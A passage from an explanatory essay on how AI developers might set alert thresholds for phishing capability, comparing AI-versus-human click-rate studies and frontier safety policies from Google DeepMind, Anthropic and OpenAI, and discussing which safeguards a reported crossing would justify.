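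Gemini 3 Pro, for example, passed the alert threshold by solving 11 of Google DeepMind's 12 hardest cyber challenges, up from six for the previous generation. The company also tested it on 13 challenges that were more realistic, each a complete attack in several steps, and it solved none of them. Google DeepMind therefore concluded that the model hadn't reached the main threshold, but continued to apply safeguards.

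For phishing, the alert level would have to be low enough that AI couldn't reach parity before the next test. If the parity ratio grows by a factor of g between tests, the alert level is 1/g. Hoxhunt's series gives two possible speeds, a rise of 18% a year or growth to two and a half times the starting value.

| Growth in the parity ratio | Alert level if the next test is in six months | Alert level if it is in a year |
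|---|---|---|
| 18% a year | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| 2.5 times a year | 0.63 | 0.40 |

The alert level of 0.85, which assumes yearly tests and slow growth, would have worked for Hoxhunt. AI's ratio was 0.91 in November 2024, so the alert would have come four months before the reported crossing. But the faster growth rate, which calls for an alert at 0.40, comes from the last four months of that same series. The overall ratio was above 0.40 in every test that published enough data to calculate it, starting with the Twitter program of 2016, so an alert at that level would have gone off in all of them and been uninformative.

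Anthropic had a similar problem with the safety buffer in its first policy, which required that models still be below a threshold after a sixfold increase in effective computing power. On its policy updates page, Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that its tests in one area were not designed to establish that buffer, and that its methods couldn't predict one with confidence. It replaced the fixed buffer with informal estimates in October 2024. Phishing researchers have much less data for setting such a buffer.

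An alert could still be useful if the developer accounted for uncertainty by comparing the upper end of the 95% interval, instead of the estimate itself, with the alert level. A small test with a wide interval would then trigger the alert more easily than a large one, which would give companies a reason to run large tests. With an alert level of 0.85, Braunschweig's result would not trigger the alert, because the upper end of its interval was 0.62. The Harvard-led tie of 2024 would, because its interval reached 1.66.

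### What a crossing could justify

In August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that its upcoming Astra model had reached the critical level for cyberattacks, a conclusion it had come to the night before. Acting without proof, because a capability can't be ruled out, makes sense when the possible harm is extreme and the evidence is new. It would be a poor standard for phishing, because nobody could have ruled out parity in most of the small tests of the past decade.

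A single reported crossing justifies a second test, preferably by an independent group that uses the same human baseline. If that test confirms the result, the developer could look harder for misuse. Google DeepMind's list of possible safeguards for dangerous models includes monitoring, action against abusive accounts and identity checks. For phishing, these should focus on accounts that write personalised emails to large numbers of strangers, because AI changes the harm most through volume. Sales teams also write such emails, which makes misuse harder to identify.

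A crossing wouldn't justify very expensive protection against model theft. Google DeepMind recommends only moderately strong security for a model that reaches its manipulation threshold, because the harm would develop slowly and society could defend itself. The argument is even stronger for phishing, since a thief could already download an open model that writes usable spear phishing.

Employers can act before a crossing by introducing login methods that don't work on a fake website and requiring staff to confirm payments by phoning a number they already know. These measures work the same way whoever wrote the email, and they reduce the share of clicks that lead to a loss. Halving that share would offset a doubling of the click rate, which is a far larger increase than the 24% lead that Hoxhunt reported.
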